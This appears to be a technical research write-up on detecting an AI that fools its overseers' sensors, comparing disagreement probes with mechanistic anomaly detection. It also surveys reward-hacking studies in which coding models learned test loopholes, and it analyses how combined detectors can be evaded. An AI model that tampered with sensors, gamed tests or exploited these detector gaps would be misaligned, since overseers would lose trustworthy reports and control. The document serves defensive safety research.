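The original results are as Daniels and colleagues quote them. The slightly lower figure of 0.93 for the vault comes from Roger and colleagues' discussion of thresholds.

Tamper probing scored 0.10 higher on the stories in the later study, although Daniels and colleagues were trying to run the same method as before. They suspect the increase came from small differences in the underlying network, which depends on random starting weights and the order of the data, but they can't rule out a more substantial difference. They therefore warn against comparing their scores directly with the earlier ones.

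That warning makes it impossible to say whether disagreement beat anomaly detection. Daniels and colleagues didn't rerun dirtiness probing, which might have improved as much as tamper probing did, so ACE's vault score of roughly 0.975 or higher can't be fairly compared with dirtiness probing's 0.91. The only fair comparison is between ACE and tamper probing. ACE nearly matched tamper probing on the vault but scored lower on the stories.

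ACE did this with less information, which could matter in practice. An AI that is penalized whenever its sensors conflict has a reason to tamper completely or not at all, and tamper probing would then have few conflicting cases to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering, or that developers could train a version of the AI with a weaker penalty for conflict and run it somewhere safer. ACE can be used without either step, though its unlabeled data must still contain some successful tampering.

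### When disagreement is just a "no"

Although ACE trains its heads to disagree, the benchmark doesn't really test a disagreement flag. Let t be the probability that the truth head gives to "the diamond is safe", and let m be the probability that the sensor head gives to "all sensors report success". If we treat the two verdicts as independent, the probability that they differ is

D = m(1 − t) + t(1 − m) = m − (2m − 1)t

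The benchmark scores detectors only on cases in which every sensor reports success. An accurate sensor head gives these cases an m near 1, so D is approximately 1 − t. With m = 0.95, for example, a case with t = 0.9 has a D of 0.14, and one with t = 0.2 has a D of 0.77. As long as m is the same for every case and above 0.5, ranking the cases by D gives the same order as ranking them by 1 − t, and therefore the same AUROC, so flagging disagreement between the two heads is equivalent to flagging a low t.

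The sensor head helps during training because it can learn the rival interpretation of the trusted labels, leaving the other head to learn the truth. After training, it adds almost no information because the operators can already see that the readings are good. These AUROCs therefore measure how well the other head tracks the truth.

Burns's proposal has to handle a harder case, where a search returns several truth-like features and nobody knows which one is the truth. In the benchmark, the heads are permitted to disagree in only one way, with the truth head outputting "no", so it's clear in advance which head is which. Having more truth-like features would also cause more false alarms, and an experiment with two heads can't show how many.

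Both of ACE's heads also learn from trusted labels, while Burns's search would use none. ACE's success is therefore evidence that a network's activations can support two readings of the same labels, but not evidence that a search without labels would find them.

The gap between the proposal and the experiments is wider for MAD. Neither study could test a real explanation, and dirtiness probing is only a rough substitute for one. Keenan and colleagues' detector, which compares how losses respond to changes in the weights, might be a better substitute. They applied it to backdoors, adversarial inputs and inputs unlike the training data. Testing it on the vault programs would be a natural next step.

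### Tampering that models learn by themselves

In the benchmark, people wrote the tampering or asked GPT-4 to write it, and no AI was trying to get past a detector. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They gave language models programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. For example, a program could pass by returning a special object that counts as equal to anything. They used a complete set of tests, which didn't affect the reward, to check which solutions worked.

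In the main experiment, which used a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the rewarded tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. Near the end of training, about 65% of the model's solutions were hacks, meaning they scored at least 80% on the rewarded tests and under 10% on the complete ones.

Beigi and colleagues also tracked how the model reasoned about a fixed set of hacks. Between steps 40 and 200 of training, the share it treated as correct solutions fell from 82% to 14%, while the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. If this written reasoning reflects what the model represents internally, a truth probe would miss many hacks early in training because the model represents them as correct. Later, the model would often represent both that a solution is wrong and that the tests will accept it, which is the conflict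 a disagreement flag needs.

They found some evidence of this in the activations. One direction predicted how highly other language models rated the model's assessment of whether a solution solved the task (AUROC 0.86). Another predicted their ratings of its understanding of what the tests would accept (AUROC 0.90). Removing both, along with a third direction for reasoning about exploits, reduced the rate of hacking by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding ability, which suggests that the directions influence what the model does.

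However, these directions aren't yet a pair of truth-like features. The ratings appear to measure how clearly the model makes each judgment, not whether the judgment is "yes" or "no". Beigi and colleagues also recorded the activations while asking the model about a finished solution, so a monitor of this kind would need an extra question for every answer. They didn't use the directions to flag hacks. A direct test would train one probe on "this solves the problem" and another on "the tests will accept this", then check whether the probes disagree on hacks and agree on honest solutions.

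*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes probes that aim to detect hacks directly. For programming, the training data are answers to 704 problems from the original model and from three training runs in which the model learned to cheat. An automatic checker labels each answer as a hack or not. Such probes can show how much information about cheating the activations contain, much like the probe with true labels in Roger and colleagues' benchmark. But the checker can label the hacks only because the experimenters know the loophole, whereas the overseers in the vault problem don't know how the AI has fooled their sensors.

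## Using the two methods together

The disagreement flag and MAD miss different failures. MAD should catch a theft even if every probe tracks human opinion, and probes can catch the glass diamonds that MAD accepts. How much running both helps depends on how operators combine the two verdicts and how often both methods fail on the same input.

### Flag the input if either method fires

Suppose the disagreement flag misses 20% of tampering and wrongly flags 5% of good inputs, while MAD misses 30% and wrongly flags 10%. These rates are invented, since nobody can run MAD yet. If operators act on either flag, they miss tampering only when both methods miss it. If the two methods' errors are independent, this happens in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of tampering cases, and 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% of good inputs are wrongly flagged.

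The two methods' errors may not be independent. If MAD misses every theft that the disagreement flag misses, operators still miss 20% of thefts, and adding MAD only produces more false alarms.

Now suppose tampering occurs once in 1,000 cases, so 100,000 cases include 100 with tampering. If the two methods' errors are independent, the combined rule catches 94 of those 100 and raises about 14,486 false alarms, so only about 0.6% of its flags are real. The disagreement flag alone would catch 80 and raise 4,995 false alarms, so 1.6% of its flags would be real. The combined rule therefore raises about 680 more false alarms for each additional case it catches.

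That could still be worthwhile. Operators who choose among many plans can discard 14.5% of the good ones with little loss. False alarms are a much bigger problem if a person has to investigate each flag, or if a robber is already in the vault and only one plan would work.

### Flag the input only if both methods fire

Requiring both flags can reduce the false alarms that MAD raises on harmless novelty. If the AI defends the diamond with a swarm of nanobots, MAD will probably flag the plan, but the probes should agree that the diamond is safe, so operators let the plan through. With the same rates and independent errors, the false alarm rate falls to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, and about 10% of flags are real.

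The rule misses anything that either method misses, including the glass diamonds and the theft that fools every probe. It catches only 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of tampering, and an AI can evade it by finding a gap in just one of the methods.

Many monitoring systems save money by applying a version of this rule in sequence. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends starting with probes, which need little compute, and running more compute-intensive analysis only on the conversations they flag. If the second stage can clear an input, a final flag requires both stages to fire. Probes would be the sensible first stage here because Keenan and colleagues' detector is slow. The order affects how much compute the system uses but not which inputs are flagged in the end.

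Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, measured both rules on a real pair of detectors used to spot replies in which a language model showed a trait such as sycophancy. One detector was a classifier on the internal representation of a small auditor model, and the other was a large language model that read the reply and answered yes or no. The counts below follow from Shin's results.

| Rule | Caught, out of 225 | False alarms, out of 495 |
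|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 161 | 2 |
| Auditor alone | 151 | 123 |
| Either | 198 | 125 |
| Both | 114 | 0 |

Zero false alarms in 495 cases is less reassuring than it looks, because a detector with an actual false alarm rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. If the trait appeared once in 1,000 replies, only about 8% of that detector's flags would be correct. Another automatic judge also supplied the labels, so the language model may have scored well partly because it is similar to that judge.

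### How often detectors fail together

Mallen and colleagues point out that a method for eliciting knowledge can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing sources, as long as its errors are decorrelated with theirs. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses. Then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

In the invented example, every 0.1 of correlation adds about 1.8 percentage points to the 6% that both methods miss. Complete overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76 rather than 1, because two events with different frequencies can't be perfectly correlated.

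*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied this formula to pairs of language models, drawn from 15 open models, and measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. The errors of truth probes had a correlation of 0.28 between models, slightly higher than the 0.25 for the models' written answers. Probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because each probe was more accurate.

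The next table applies a correlation of 0.28 to both the misses and the false alarms in the example. The last column again assumes one case of tampering in 1,000.

| Rule | Errors | Tampering missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement flag alone | – | 20% | 5% | 1.6% |
| MAD alone | – | 30% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Either | Independent | 6% | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| Either | Correlation 0.28 | 11.1% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
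| Either | Full overlap | 20% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Both | Independent | 44% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Both | Correlation 0.28 | 38.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Both | Full overlap | 30% | 5% | 1.4% |

Even this modest correlation removes most of the benefit of requiring both flags. Good inputs that trigger one method now tend to trigger the other, so the share of flags that are real falls from about 10% to under 3%.

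A simpler option is to change the threshold of the better detector. If the disagreement flag's scores for good and bad inputs follow bell curves of equal width, loosening its threshold until its false alarm rate reaches 12.7% would reduce its miss rate to about 9%. That is lower than the 11.1% from combining it with MAD when the two detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.28. If their errors are independent, the combination does slightly better, with a miss rate of 6% compared with 7.7% for the disagreement flag alone at the same false alarm rate.

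The bell-curve assumption understates the advantage of combining the methods if the thefts that the disagreement flag misses are true blind spots, where the probes give exactly the verdicts they would give for a safe diamond. Loosening the threshold to 14.5% false alarms would then reduce the misses only from 20% to 18%. A second method is worth its false alarms mainly when it covers blind spots like these, and much less so when it only adds another noisy signal on borderline cases.

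The 0.28 figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from probes on two different models. The disagreement flag and MAD would examine the same model in different ways, so their errors could overlap more or less than this. The errors of Shin's two detectors had a correlation of about 0.1. Both detectors missed 27 of the 225 replies, compared with about 21 if their misses had been independent. The correlations of up to 0.99 that Johnston and colleagues found between anomaly detectors don't belong in the formula, because they measure whether the detectors did well on the same datasets and layers, not whether they made mistakes on the same inputs.

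Detectors seem to complement each other better when they examine different things. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The scores of an internal probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers, although all were trained on the same distribution. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped many more attacks than combining two classifiers.

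But a lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared mistakes. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families rather than the same family, the correlation between probe errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

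Measuring the overlap normally requires labeled examples of tampering, which operators may not have. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this need by giving two probes a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both probes accept both claims, they share a mistake, and operators can tell this without knowing which claim is false. Counting these cases gives a lower bound on the rate of shared errors. The bound would be close to zero for CCS probes, because CCS trains them not to contradict themselves. After a theft, two such probes could both accept "the diamond is safe" and reject "the diamond is gone", and the count would not include this shared error.

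Any measured overlap can also become outdated. If developers train a model against either flag, the model may learn to avoid that flag without becoming more trustworthy.

### Anomaly detection on the probes' outputs

The rules so far reduce each method to a yes or a no. Another option is to feed the probes' outputs into an anomaly detector, as Mallen and colleagues did with their quirky models. Pooling more features isn't enough, since Johnston and colleagues got no improvement from combining activations with attributions. But probe outputs are a more selective summary.

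The detector starts with a truth probe on every layer. For each question, it takes the log-odds from each probe, ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probe's probability that the answer is true. It puts the log-odds from all L layers into one list, x = (ℓ₁, …, ℓ_L). It then fits a Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions, to the lists for Alice's easy questions. A new question's score is the Mahalanobis distance of its list from the average of those lists.

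The detector is given no examples of Bob. In telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's, it averaged an AUROC of 0.95 over 11 datasets with the best types of probe and 0.90 with CCS probes. The weak results came mainly from three datasets on which the models barely answered differently for the two characters. With one of the best types of probe, the detector scored at least 0.994 on each of the other datasets.

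The detector works partly like a disagreement flag, because late-layer probes sometimes track the model's output and so can disagree with middle-layer probes on Bob's wrong answers. But it checks whether the pattern of probe outputs is normal, rather than counting how many probes classify an answer as true or false.

Suppose there are only two probes, one on a middle layer and one on a late layer. On the trusted questions, each probe's log-odds have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between the two probes' log-odds is 0.95.

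| Middle layer | Late layer | Distance | Do the verdicts conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | No |
| 2 | −2 | 6.3 | Yes |
| 8 | 8 | 4.1 | No |
| 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither probe has a view |

The second row shows an ordinary conflict that a vote would also catch. If the two probes had been uncorrelated on the trusted questions, the same conflict would have a distance of only 1.4. The detector therefore ignores conflicts with a probe that often disagrees on good inputs, which would reduce the false alarms from a long list of candidate features. A probe that rarely disagrees could still cause false alarms, because a rare conflict produces a large distance.

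In the third row, the probes agree, but with far more confidence than usual. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives an example where this might matter. One kind of probe failed to detect a model called the Fanatic at any of the layers tested while the model was processing its own rationalizations, so a vote among those layers would also have failed. But the scores reached 15.15, compared with about 0.55 for the base model, and a detector that responds to unusually high scores as well as low ones might have flagged them. The high scores may just reflect the words the Fanatic wrote, so such a detector could also flag harmless text in the same style.

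The last row shows a weakness of the Gaussian. The trusted questions form two groups, one with true answers and one with false ones, and the average lies between them, where there may be hardly any trusted questions. An input that leaves both probes completely undecided therefore looks perfectly normal. Operators of the vault could avoid this by fitting the Gaussian only to trusted cases where the diamond is safe.

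### How the name may flatter the result

The AUROC of 0.95 probably overstates how well this detector would catch tampering. Every trusted prompt contains "Alice", so the name's effect on the activations never varies in the trusted set. Replacing it with "Bob" may shift each probe's log-odds a little. In the fourth row of the table, a shift of 0.8 in opposite directions raises the distance from 1.0 to 2.7, although both probes still classify the answer as true. AUROC depends only on ranking, so a small, consistent shift like this could produce a high AUROC.

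The results suggest that the detector responds to more than conflict between the truth and the model's output. The two agree whenever Bob's rule is right. If the rule were right half the time, a detector that responded only to this conflict could score at most 0.75, because it would have to guess on the half where they agree. The detector scored 1.00 on several datasets. It could be picking up Bob's different way of reaching the answer, as MAD is supposed to, or just his name.

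Johnston and colleagues compared the original two names with their larger set only for a detector that reads activations, not for one that reads lists of probe outputs. The obvious next experiment is to run Mallen and colleagues' detector on the 32-name version.

Hard questions might all look unusual next to easy ones, so an operator who set the threshold using easy questions might flag most of Alice's correct answers to hard ones. Mallen and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold could be difficult for this reason. Their AUROC doesn't reflect the problem because they compare hard questions with other hard questions.

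### Asking why the probes agree

If every probe tracks human opinion, the probes can all agree and show their usual pattern even after a successful theft. One could try to catch this case by applying MAD to the probes' agreement. This design combines ARC's two-sensor rule with Burns's probes and is not a published proposal.

The behavior to explain would be that two probes both give "the diamond is safe" a high probability. One way to measure it is

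f(x) = (ℓ₁(x) − μ₁)(ℓ₂(x) − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the probes' average log-odds on the trusted set. The average of f over the trusted set is the covariance of the two probes. Suppose an explanation attributes 99% of it to whether the diamond is there and 1% to misleading footage. After a theft, f may be just as high as usual, but the part of the explanation that involves the diamond accounts for none of it. Operators would flag the agreement because it has an unusual cause.

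This design could extend MAD to statements that no sensor measures, such as "this plan will leave people unharmed". If two probes both accept that statement, their agreement is a behavior for MAD to explain. The design could also tolerate novelty better than MAD alone, because a new defense would still make the probes agree by keeping the diamond safe, just as it makes two sensors agree under ARC's rule.

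Probes are less independent than sensors. A camera and a pressure plate are separate devices that both respond to the diamond, whereas two probes read the same network. If both probes track human opinion, their first common cause may be a feature for what people would believe. That feature explains their agreement equally well on the trusted set and after a theft, so a method that stops at the first common cause finds nothing unusual. Operators would have to trace the causes further back, to why the model represents people as believing that the diamond is safe. This is close to ordinary MAD and may bring back the false alarms from harmless novelty.

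Choosing one probe for truth and one for human opinion would avoid the shared feature. But if the truth probe worked, the two probes would disagree after a theft and an ordinary disagreement flag would catch it, so the design adds the least in the case where it is easiest to apply.

It also needs explanations that ARC can't yet produce for trained networks. A rough substitute could use attribution patching to estimate which attention heads the agreement depends on, then flag inputs where the agreement depends on unusual heads.

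In the closest published experiment, Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to find false claims among those that two models' probes both accept. With one type of probe, its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of data used in training, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A classifier that used one model's activations did as well as one that used both, and an ordinary truth probe did better. In that setting, a more accurate probe was more useful than any sign of shared error in the joint activations. This is some evidence against the idea that mistaken agreement leaves a distinctive statistical pattern, though the classifier used no information about what caused the agreement.

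Gorbett and colleagues also tried a score that needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It rates agreement as more suspect when the less confident probe is nearly undecided, and it reached 0.77 with another type of probe. Operators could use it today, but it would help little with the vault, because people there are most confident when the doctored footage is most convincing.
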